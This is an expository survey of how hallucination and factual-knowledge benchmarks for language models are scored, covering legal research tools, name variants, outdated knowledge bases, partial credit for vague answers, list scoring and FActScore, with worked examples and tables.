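El Hamdani and colleagues write that models "hallucinate significantly less" than Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Legal Fictions*, and they attribute the difference to allowing for wordy answers. The earlier study asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 13B about US federal court cases. It drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts.

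The study has 14 main tasks, which range from confirming that a case exists to stating its central holding (the legal rule it established). Nine of them have stored answers. For the other five, the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the answers. This gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can make the same mistake twice. On the tasks with stored answers, the rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates are shares of all questions, and refusals count as non-hallucinations.

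GPT-4 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, but its results varied widely between tasks and courts. The table shows its rates when the prompt included sample questions.

| Task | Supreme Court (%) | Courts of appeals (%) | District courts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the case exists | 18.1 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Name the court | 0.0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| Give the citation | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
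| Name the opinion's author | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Say whether the court affirmed or reversed | 45.2 | 49.8 | not asked |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.8 |

Strict matching is unlikely to explain most of these errors. Dahl and colleagues accepted approximate matches for authors' names and quotations, and they used software designed to read citations to compare them. GPT-4 did little better than a coin toss at saying whether a court affirmed or reversed, a task in which variations in names and wordiness don't matter. Some tasks did require an exact match, such as giving the year in which a later case overruled an earlier one, so a few correct answers may still have been marked wrong.

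The two studies also use different denominators, so comparing them requires converting El Hamdani and colleagues' results into wrong answers as a share of all questions. Mistral attempted 94.2% of the questions and got 37.0% of those wrong under substring match, so its hallucination rate was 35%. The eight models' rates range from 9% to 43%. Llama 2 7B had the lowest rate and declined 83% of the questions. When it was not invited to decline, its rate was 57%.

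That is still 31 points below the 88% that Dahl and colleagues found for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family. A smaller model is unlikely to know more law, so El Hamdani and colleagues' questions were probably easier. They took their cases and laws from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which favour well-known ones, whereas Dahl and colleagues sampled from all published federal decisions. In Dahl and colleagues' Supreme Court sample, three of the four models hallucinated much less often on roughly the most prominent tenth of cases.

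The questions also differ in what they ask for. Many of El Hamdani and colleagues' jurisdiction questions need only the name of a country, while Dahl and colleagues asked which of 94 district courts had decided a case. In Dahl and colleagues' study, GPT-4's hallucination rate on the court question was 83% for district courts but zero for the Supreme Court, because the citation in the prompt identifies that court. A different mix of cases could therefore change a model's overall rate greatly, even under the same scoring rule.

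The wording of the prompt also affects the hallucination rate. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0% without sample questions and 100% with them. GPT-3.5 was wrong about who wrote these opinions about 97% of the time, so it is very unlikely to have quoted all of them accurately, and the 0% probably means that it refused to answer.

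A like-for-like comparison would use the same model, cases, prompt, scoring rule and denominator. The best question to start with is who wrote the majority opinion, which appears in both studies and makes up 1,704 of El Hamdani and colleagues' questions. The comparison would have to exclude cases from other countries, since the earlier study covers only US federal courts. Both teams released their questions and Llama 2 13B is free to download, so anyone could run this test.

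### The dispute over commercial legal research tools

Lawyers can also buy research tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some vendors said this method eliminated or avoided hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim by putting 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without a database. People with legal expertise labelled every answer.

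An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or was misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. A true answer could therefore count as a hallucination because of its citation. Refusals and correct statements without a citation counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
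| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42 | 25 | 33 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. To check the labels, a fourth labeller independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (κ = 0.77).

Longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinations here too, because one false statement is enough. Magesh and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. If both tools made errors equally often per word, making Lexis+ AI's answers as long as Westlaw's would raise its rate from 17% to about 26%. On that rough assumption, length accounts for about half of the gap.

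Some of the vendors' objections were not about the definition. The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested a practical guidance product on general legal research (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. LexisNexis pointed out that it had released a new version of its product since the test.

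Thomson Reuters also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it", according to Practice Source. That is more than double the 42% in the study, but the two figures may be based on very different questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard ones, such as questions about overturned cases and issues on which courts disagree. They say their rates are not estimates of how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use.

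The vendors' other replies concern the definition. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". The company advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Pfeifer explained that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. LexisNexis's *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* adds that "our promise to you is not perfection".

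Thomson Reuters had made a similar claim. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, had told LawNext that searching a database reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". He added that the company seldom saw "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". But in a press release, the company defined hallucinations more broadly, as plausible responses that are "completely false".

The table applies three definitions to four answers. The first two answers came from Westlaw's tool, and the other two are based on hypothetical examples in the study.

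| Answer | Invented source or provision | False statement | False or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* decided the opposite of what it did | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correctly says that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | No | No | Yes |
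| Makes the same correct statement without a citation | No | No | No |

The study's rates use the definition in the last column, while the vendors' strongest claims fit the narrowest one. A tool can therefore have a 17% hallucination rate even if its links always lead to real cases. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. The answer was false even though the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense.

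The narrowest definition would probably lower the rates a great deal. Of the ten Westlaw hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, one invents a provision and nine make false statements about real laws, policies or cases. The researchers picked these ten as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each type is. But the examples suggest that much of what the vendors' definition leaves out is plainly false, and that a lawyer would have to read the cited case to notice.

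Misgrounded answers are more open to disagreement. The researchers count citations of overruled cases as misgrounded, although they accept that such a case can still help a lawyer begin their research. The headline rates combine false and misgrounded answers, so readers can't tell how much lower they would be if only false statements counted.

Even the narrow claim may have exceptions. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025. Those citations would contradict LexisNexis's promise only if they had links.

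## Redirects and the names used in questions

The name used in a question can change a score, as can the names in an accepted-answer list. Benchmarks built from knowledge bases usually call each person or thing by one standard name, and a model that answers correctly under that name may fail under another. When researchers swapped names in PopQA, one such benchmark, the mark changed in 23.7% of question pairs.

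### What a score under one name measures

For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA to measure how many facts language models have memorised. They sampled facts from Wikidata, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, *Lady Susan*, author, Jane Austen). They made about 14,000 questions by inserting the subjects' names into templates, one for each of 16 relations, and scored the answers by substring match.

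PopQA's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists each subject's aliases and Wikipedia title in separate columns, but the question uses only the main name. Mallen and colleagues found that the results barely changed when they tried several templates, which varied the words around the name but not the name itself. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated facts in AI agents' memory, also names entities by their English labels in Wikidata.

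GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA's questions correctly, but this does not necessarily mean that it knew 35% of the facts. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría et al., 2022) describes how researchers usually assume that a model knows a fact if it completes a sentence correctly, such as "Paris is the capital of" with "France". *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) goes further and uses the share of facts that a model gets right to estimate how many parameters it has.

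Such a knowledge rate is the share of facts that a model can produce when the question uses one particular name. It can overstate knowledge, because a correct answer may be a guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models use clues in people's names to answer questions about nationality, and often answer "red" when asked for a colour. The rate can also understate knowledge when the name is ambiguous. In a copy of PopQA on Hugging Face, one question is about the producer of "Escape", meaning the film that Wikipedia lists as "Escape (1930 film)". A model that can name Basil Dean as that film's producer could still answer with the producer of another *Escape*.

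### The same fact under two names

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of name matters. Its dataset, RedirectQA, takes alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which are titles that forward the reader to an article with a different title. For example, "NYT" leads to "The New York Times". The researchers asked for each fact using both the article's title and a redirect, and accepted the same answers both times.

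They started from Wikidata facts in PopQA's 16 relations and left out subjects that shared a name with another entity, which should exclude cases like "Escape". They also dropped any redirect that matched an English label in Wikidata. This left 14,672 facts, each with one version that uses the title, plus 15,888 versions that use a redirect instead. Every version comes in two wordings, one from PopQA and one that GPT-4o wrote, for a total of 61,120 questions.

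Before building RedirectQA, the researchers ran a pilot on PopQA with Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. They added redirects to 4,292 facts and compared the model's answers on 14,489 pairs of questions.

| | Title: right | Title: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect: right | 4,285 | 608 | 4,893 |
| Redirect: wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 | 9,596 |
| Total | 7,106 | 7,383 | 14,489 |

Pythia was right in 49.0% of the pairs under the title and 33.8% under the redirect. With the redirect, it missed 40% of the pairs it had answered correctly under the title and correctly answered 8% of those it had missed. These are percentages of name pairs rather than facts, and a fact with many redirects appears in many pairs, so Pythia's ordinary PopQA score may be different.

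The 608 pairs in which only the redirect produced a correct answer show that Wikipedia's title is not always the best name for testing a model. In RedirectQA, for instance, Pythia answered that José García Castro plays baseball, but gave the right sport, soccer, when asked about him as "Pepillo II". Nishida and colleagues suggest that the title that suits human readers may not be the name that most reliably gets a fact from a model. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Soccer is a likely guess for a player with a Spanish nickname, so the right answer does not show that Pythia had learned anything about Pepillo II.

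The full study covers 13 models: four sizes of Pythia, four of OLMo 2, two small open-sci-ref models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o mini. For every model, changing the name in a question changed whether some answers were marked correct. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. All 13 are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

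The mark changed more often for some kinds of redirect than for others. Some redirects belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to more than 15,888.

| Kind of redirect | Versions | Example | Consistency with the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Usually in between |
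| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |

Within the last group, initialisms such as "NYT" were the hardest, while long names were easier, perhaps because they often repeat part of the title. The pattern was similar for both question wordings. Some redirects are hard to interpret without context. The dataset includes 977 surnames and 395 given names, and a surname alone can suggest a different person even if it matches no other label in Wikidata.

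A model might fail on "NYT" because it doesn't know what the letters stand for. To test this, the researchers asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names meant the same entity. It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and no for 71% of the false ones, which is barely better than chance. It recognised about half of the initialisms but only 31% of the spelling variants, even though spelling variants had given the steadier answers. So failure to connect the names, at least as this test measures it, doesn't explain the order in the table.

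### How often a name appears in training

If a model learned each fact separately for every name an entity has, its accuracy on questions that use a given name should depend on how often that name appeared in its training text. Nishida and colleagues checked this for the ten models whose training text is public. They used software that links mentions in text to Wikipedia articles, then counted how often each entity appeared under any name and how often under the exact name in the question.

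Accuracy rose with both counts. Since the two counts also rise together, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely one count tracks accuracy after controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B and article titles, the partial correlation was 0.15 for the entity's total count and −0.01 for the title's own count. This suggests that text using other names for the entity helps the model answer questions that use the title. For redirects, the figures were 0.15 and 0.06, so the particular name seems to matter a little too. For the largest OLMo 2 model and redirects, the partial correlation was higher for the name's own count (0.11) than for the entity's total count (0.07).

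These relationships are weak. Even before removing the overlap, the correlation between total count and accuracy on questions that used titles was 0.24 for Pythia-12B, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The analysis also covers only about 14% of the question versions, because the software had to find both the entity and the exact name in the training text. Still, all ten models were more accurate on entities that appear more often, both when questions used titles and when they used redirects. PopQA's central claim, that models do worse on less popular entities, therefore does not seem to depend on its choice of names.

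### Redirects that are not synonyms

*WikiHist.html* (2020), a dataset of past versions of Wikipedia, describes redirects as forwarding readers to a "synonymous page", as "Niue Island" does for "Niue". But Wikipedia also redirects some book titles to the article about the book's author. Treating every redirect as another name would therefore produce questions about where a book was born. The same mistake in an accepted-answer set would cause false acceptances, because a model could pass a question about who wrote a book by repeating the book's title.

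Nishida and colleagues avoided this by using the categories that Wikipedia attaches to many redirects. They picked 33 common categories by hand, including birth names, former names, initialisms and misspellings, and discarded all other redirects. This gives a cleaner set of names than a full list of redirects, but it also drops good synonyms that nobody has categorised.

A list of aliases is an alternative to redirects, and which works better can depend on the metric. Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) compared the two in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, using a search task from TREC, a series of tests for search systems. A user describes something whose name they can't recall, and the system has to find its Wikipedia article. The researchers asked a language model for up to 20 article titles. If a title had no exact match, they looked it up among either redirects or aliases.

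They made six comparisons, using two models and three sets of queries. Searching with aliases found the right article more often in five of the six, by up to 2.1 percentage points. Redirects scored higher in all six on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit when the right article is nearer the top of the first ten results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the third set, switching from redirects to aliases raised the share of articles found from 63.4% to 64.4% but lowered NDCG@10 from 0.59 to 0.52. One possible reason is that an alias can match several articles, which brings in a few more right ones but pushes others down the list. A benchmark that marks single answers doesn't rank results, so it would not show the effect of these extra matches.

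### When the knowledge base changes

Facts and names can change after a benchmark's makers copy them. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) reports that Wikidata held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, and it uses deleted and deprecated statements as signs of low quality. According to *WikiHist.html*, the same redirect may also lead to different articles at different times. A benchmark therefore needs a date for its list of accepted names as well as for its facts.

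A correct answer can be marked wrong if it uses an old name. Alivanistos and colleagues asked GPT-3 where the programmer Kent Beck had worked, and its answer included "Facebook". The stored answer was "Meta Platforms", the name Facebook, Inc. took in October 2021, so they listed the reply among GPT-3's failures.

Wikidata's editors also merge records that describe the same thing. The old identifier then forwards to the surviving record, but a benchmark that compares identifiers will treat the old and surviving ones as different entities unless its makers follow the forwarding. Sometimes researchers can't recover a name from an identifier. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) dropped questions whose answers they could not name, which cut the test set of a benchmark called Mintaka from 4,000 questions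 to 2,814. They say that some identifiers had changed and they could not find the original copies of the database, and that other answers were categories rather than entities. They don't count these cases separately, so we don't know how much of the 30% loss came from merged records and other identifier changes.

One solution is to fix the date. *KILT* (2020) combines several benchmarks and ties them all to a copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019. It used redirects to find articles whose titles had changed, and removed test answers whose supporting text no longer matched closely enough. A fixed copy keeps scores comparable, but its facts go out of date. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) gives the example of QAnswer, a question-answering system that still named Donald Trump as US president on 11 March 2021, seven weeks after Joe Biden took office. *StaleBench* instead makes the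 date part of the test. It contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, with labels for the value that was current in each year.

In *QALD-9-plus* (2022), Perevalov, Usbeck and colleagues compared the QALD-9 benchmark's stored answers with newer data. QALD-9 keeps a database query with each question, so they reran the queries on a newer version of DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. For 86 of the 150 test questions, the old and new sets of answers overlapped by half or less. New office-holders explain some of the changes, but DBpedia had also gained missing information and changed its structure, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the old answer was wrong. *CBench* (2021) reports that such structural changes had stopped some stored queries from returning any result. Benchmarks without stored queries are even harder to update, because people must check every answer.

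Li's audit comes closer to counting bad reference answers. It covered 557 questions about obscure Wikidata facts and led to 119 changes. Li added a detail such as a country to 64 questions to make the subject clear. The audit's example of an unclear subject is "In what year was Putnam founded?" Li replaced another 51 questions and corrected the reference answers to the remaining four (the paper elsewhere gives five). Some facts were out of date. For example, Wikidata still listed Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. Only 25% of headquarters facts passed a web check, compared with about 95% of founding years. Li made only about 120 such checks across all types of fact, so the 25% figure is probably based on very few.

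Every question with a corrected answer moved from the hardest of the benchmark's seven levels to the fifth, because models previously marked wrong had been right. Bad reference answers make questions look difficult, so they are probably most common among a benchmark's hardest questions, which best separate the strongest models.

### Whether a fact available under one name is known

RedirectQA includes a case in which Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. The model can reasonably be said to know Guetta's occupation. Someone can know where Mark Twain was born but not where Samuel Clemens was born, because they don't know that both names belong to one man. The frequency results give this view some support, since accuracy under a title depended on how often the entity appeared under any name. If one right answer is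 enough to count as knowing a fact, Pythia knew the fact in 53.2% of the pilot's pairs.

One argument for requiring a right answer under both names is that a user who asks about Jack Back gets a false answer, whatever the model has learned about David Guetta. The comparison with people is also weak when the names differ only slightly in spelling. Pythia identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but "Stan Covaleski" as an actor, a mistake few people would make if they knew that Coveleski played baseball. Requiring both answers to be right also removes some lucky guesses. Pythia answered correctly under both names in only 29.6% of the pairs.

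The title alone gives 49.0%, four points below the lenient figure and 19 points above the strict one. For Pythia, a score based on titles is a fair estimate of how many facts the model can produce under at least one of two names, but it greatly overstates how many it can produce under both. Testing more names per fact would widen the gap between the lenient and strict figures. One standard name may therefore be good enough for estimating how much a model has stored, as Li does. To estimate how often users get the right answer, a benchmark would have to use each name as often as people do, and a list of redirects does not contain that information.

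## Answers that are less precise or incomplete

Benchmarks can also mark a true answer wrong for being less precise than the reference answer, such as naming a country instead of a city, or for giving only part of a list. Giving credit for less precise answers raised the measured accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by about five points when they answered normally, and by nearly 20 points when researchers had them answer less precisely. But giving less precise answers full marks also rewards answers that contain almost no information.

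### Scoring several levels of precision

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) repeatedly asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. It gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. To give credit for such partial knowledge, they built GRANOLA-EQ, a benchmark that lists several correct answers to each question, from most to least precise. For the place where Marcel Gaumont died, the answers are "Paris", "Île-de-France" and "France".

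The questions come from EntityQuestions, an older benchmark built from Wikidata facts. For each question, the researchers looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the entities in the question and the answer. They then asked PaLM 2-L to write less precise answers, stopping before trivial ones such as "a person". About 30% of names matched several Wikidata records, and the rule for choosing between them sometimes picked the wrong one, such as matching a question about the author of *Enduring Love* to the 2004 film instead of the novel. The researchers used a language model to find descriptions that didn't fit their questions, and removed 1,409 questions as a result.

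The final set has 12,452 questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each. Yona and colleagues checked 358 answers to 124 questions by hand and found no false ones. About 6% of the cases had a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer, and 9% had an answer that was no less precise than the one before it.

Each response gets two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the response matches any answer on the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness depends on the position *i* of the most precise answer it matches:

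informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

The constant λ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.69, each step down the list halves the credit, so "Paris" earns 1, "Île-de-France" 0.5 and "France" 0.25. The credit therefore depends on which levels the list includes. Without "Île-de-France", which PaLM 2-L added from memory, "France" would have earned 0.5.

A response matches if it shares enough words with a stored answer. "London" passed as a match for "London Borough of Sutton" with an overlap score of 0.40. "An American novelist" scores 0.50 against "an American playwright", so a threshold low enough to accept "London" can also accept false answers.

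### How much measured knowledge rose

When PaLM 2-L answered normally, 49.5% of its answers matched the original reference answer and another 5.6% matched only a less precise one. Accepting less precise answers added little because the model usually gave precise answers even when it was wrong. The researchers therefore had the models answer each question several times and then give the most precise answer consistent with all the attempts, so that three different dates in 1958 would become "1958". For these combined answers, the gap between strict accuracy and accuracy at any level of precision was nearly 20 points.

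Most of the 20-point gap consists of true answers that strict scoring would mark wrong, so the models did not answer 20 points more questions correctly. PaLM 2-M, the smaller model, was correct at some level of precision on about 50% of questions when it answered normally and about 57% when it combined its attempts. Its less precise correct answers rose from about 5% to 20%, which means that its fully precise ones fell from about 45% to 37%.

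The gap was largest for rare entities. As the entities' Wikipedia pages became less popular, the strict accuracy of combined answers fell steeply, but accuracy at any level of precision flattened out. Yona and colleagues conclude that models contain some knowledge of even very rare entities, but that it is less precise. As with PopQA's nationality questions, some of these answers may be guesses based on a person's name. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but did not measure it. The result therefore shows that models can often give a true but vague answer about a rare entity, but it is weaker evidence that they learned anything about it.

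Models newer than PaLM 2 also give more detail than they can get right. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four open models when and where prominent people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B's dates were correct 38.4% of the time, or 74.5% when cut down to the year. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four, the figure rose from 50.0% to 83.3%. A date with the right year but the wrong day or month is still false, so a hallucination rate should count it. The higher figures show how often the models could have given a true answer by leaving out the day and month.

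### The same ten answers under three rules

Ellinger and Groh also changed how less precise answers earn credit. Their weights depend on how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, rather than on its place in a list. Their data covers 1,092 cities. Naming the country leaves about 32 possible cities on average, and naming the continent leaves about 307. The weight is

weight = log(1,092 / cities left) / log(1,092)

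The right city earns 1, the right country 0.505 and the right continent 0.181.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about where people were born:

| Answers | Strict | Any level of precision | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 name the right city | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 name only the right country | 0 | 3 | 1.52 |
| 1 names only the right continent | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 name a wrong city | 0 | 0 | 0 |
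| Score | 40% | 80% | 57% |

A second model that always names a city and is right half the time scores 50% under all three rules. That is higher than the first model's score under strict scoring and lower under the other two. A third model that always names the right continent and nothing more scores 0% under strict scoring, and 100% and 18% under the other two.

Ellinger and Groh also subtract a point for each wrong answer, which lowers the first model's weighted score to 37% and the second's to zero. This penalty can change whether a method seems to work. They trained the four models to answer less precisely, or decline, when uncertain. On questions about places, this training raised three models' scores when wrong answers were penalized, but lowered all four models' scores when they weren't. By contrast, the grader for *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, gives 0.25 points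 for a "marginally relevant attempt" and nothing for a missing answer, so guessing can raise a score but not lower it.

Another approach is to give these answers a separate grade. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues use "partially correct" for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These answers count neither towards accuracy nor as hallucinations. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. The first model's hallucination rate would be 2/6, or 33%, if the grader called its four vague answers partially correct, and 6/6, or 100%, if the grader called them incorrect.

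The boundary between these grades is not always clear. In one example in the grader's prompt, a software version is "1.5.0" and the model answers "1.5". The prompt describes this answer as "correct but incomplete" but grades it incorrect. The grader in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has no partial grade, so every vague answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention.

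### Whether vague answers deserve credit

The main argument for strict scoring is that vague answers are easy to produce. Ellinger and Groh show this with a template that answers every question about a book's author with "an author". This answer is always true, so the template would score 100% under a rule that accepts any level of precision. Their best model scored 53% on the four kinds of question for which they wrote such templates.

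The same weakness can raise a trained model's score. Training increased Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these questions from 20.3% to 52.8%, but 19% of the trained model's answers were correct and no more precise than the template. The share of answers that were correct and more precise than the template rose only from 20.3% to 32.8%.

Supporters of partial credit can reply that weighting solves this problem. When Ellinger and Groh reduced the dates given by LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model they tested, to the century, its accuracy rose from 13.8% to 87.1%, but its weighted score, which includes a penalty for errors, was only 0.03 out of 1. Strict scoring also gives a correct year no more credit than an invented date, although the year may be all the user needs.

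Weighting works best for dates and places, which have natural levels. It is harder to decide whether "a Scottish writer" is more precise than "a crime novelist". Two annotators who compared the precision of 200 pairs of answers agreed on only 68% (κ = 0.55). *Granuscore* (2026) measures precision automatically, without a list of levels, but its agreement with the annotators' final labels was low (κ = 0.26). Even for places, the weights treat every city as equally likely, so a continent that is easy to guess can earn too much credit.

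*InFact* (2025) notes that "Honolulu", "United States" and the name of a hospital are all correct answers to where Barack Obama was born. According to Ellinger and Groh, the paper's training method replaces a model's correct but vague answers with more precise ones. This training would raise scores on a benchmark that requires precise answers, but not on one that accepts any level of precision.

### Incomplete lists

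The strictest rule for lists is exact-set scoring, which accepts an answer only if it contains every stored item and nothing else. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) calls an answer fully correct only if it meets this standard. Long lists are especially hard to get right under this rule. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all of an eight-item list right 66% of the time and all of a 12-item list right 54% of the time.

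Item-level scoring gives credit for each correct item. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the stored items that it found. If *m* items match, the model gave *P* items and the benchmark stores *G*, then

F1 = 2*m* / (*P* + *G*)

*WideSearch* (2025) and *DeepWideSearch* (2025) ask AI agents to fill in tables. They report how often the whole table is right, and they also give partial credit through F1 scores for rows and single cells.

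*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to score 1,183 list questions, with a median of 12 items per list. One question asks for the parts of the alimentary tract listed in training materials from the US National Cancer Institute. The eight stored items are mouth, pharynx, esophagus, stomach, small intestine, large intestine, rectum and anus. Suppose a model gives the same list, except that it writes "throat" for the pharynx and "colon" for the large intestine. Software matches the other six items, and an LLM judge decides on these two. The judge's instructions are to accept aliases, reject related but different entities, and answer "false" if unsure. "Throat" is an everyday name for the pharynx, but the colon is only part of the large intestine.

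| Judge accepts | Matches | Exact-set score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| "Throat" only | 7 | 0% | 87.5% |
| Neither | 6 | 0% | 75% |

The second row is probably the fairest result, but an unsure judge would produce the third. A false rejection counts against the tested model twice, because the rejected item is counted as extra and the stored item as missing. Here it lowers the score by 12.5 points, and on a 12-item list it would lower it by about eight. In *SGR-Bench* (2026), a judge model makes fewer such decisions, because human reviewers check the accepted aliases against the source and software scores the answers.

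Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their judge was unsure, but the judge's default in those cases is unlikely to explain the low scores. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 36.9%. Even if the judge had wrongly rejected one of the model's items on every 12-item list, the model's true score would be only about 45%. Close rankings are less certain. Phi-4 14B leads Gemma 3 12B by 1.4 points, and the judge could have produced that lead by wrongly rejecting one more item for Gemma than for Phi-4 in every six lists.

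The form of the answer may matter more. The scoring software splits answers at commas and line breaks, so "stomach, which stores food" becomes two items, one of which is counted as wrong. Of the eleven models in the main comparison, Qwen3.5-27B did best on reasoning questions about the same lists, but its F1 was only 12.2%. The way answers are split could help explain this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues instead take such mismatches as evidence that models can fail to use knowledge they have.

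### Correct answers with a false detail

A correct answer can also contain a false addition. If someone asks where the invented painter Klara Weiss died, "Bratislava, in 1910" gives the right city but the wrong year. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) told annotators to label such an answer "no hallucination" and write down the false part. Ellinger and Groh's judge marks it incorrect if the false claim is material, but the judge reads only the first sentence of each answer. In their study of legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement.

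*HalluScore* contains 827 questions in Arabic, and people labelled the answers of 17 models. The paper lists the rates of correct answers with false details as 0.00 to 0.04 "percent". But one answer in 827 is 0.12%, so these figures must be fractions, or 0% to 4%. Counting correct answers with false details as hallucinations would raise GPT-5's factual hallucination rate from 25% to about 26% and Claude Opus 4's from 33% to about 36%. The order of the eight best models would stay the same.

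The effect is small partly because the prompt asked for brief answers without details. It is larger for Claude Opus 4, whose answers averaged 25 words, than for GPT-5, whose answers averaged eight. The labelling rule also matters more to someone who wants to know whether an answer counted as correct is entirely true. Grok 4 added a false detail to about 4% of all its answers, but only about a third of its answers counted as free of hallucination under the benchmark's rule, and roughly one in eight of those contained a false detail.

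## Biographies that merge two people

A biography can contain 40 statements, so a single label for the whole text would give little information about how much of it is true. Researchers therefore split long answers into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one piece of information) and report the share that Wikipedia supports. This method can give a perfect score to a biography that combines two people with the same name. On names chosen to cause such confusion, three models' scores fell by 6 to 16 points when annotators checked whether the facts fitted one real person.

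### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each sentence into atomic facts and annotators corrected the result, splitting 18% of the facts further and merging 34%. Other annotators then checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The score of a biography *y* is

f(*y*) = (facts in *y* that Wikipedia supports) / (all facts in *y*)

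A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. Scoring whole sentences would be less precise, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Pairs of annotators agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the labels for these systems, respectively. The definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself.

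An unsupported fact may still be true. Min and colleagues found confirmation elsewhere on the web for three of 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT gave about little-known people. Annotators could also label a fact irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, which lowers the score. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65% and Perplexity's to about 85%.

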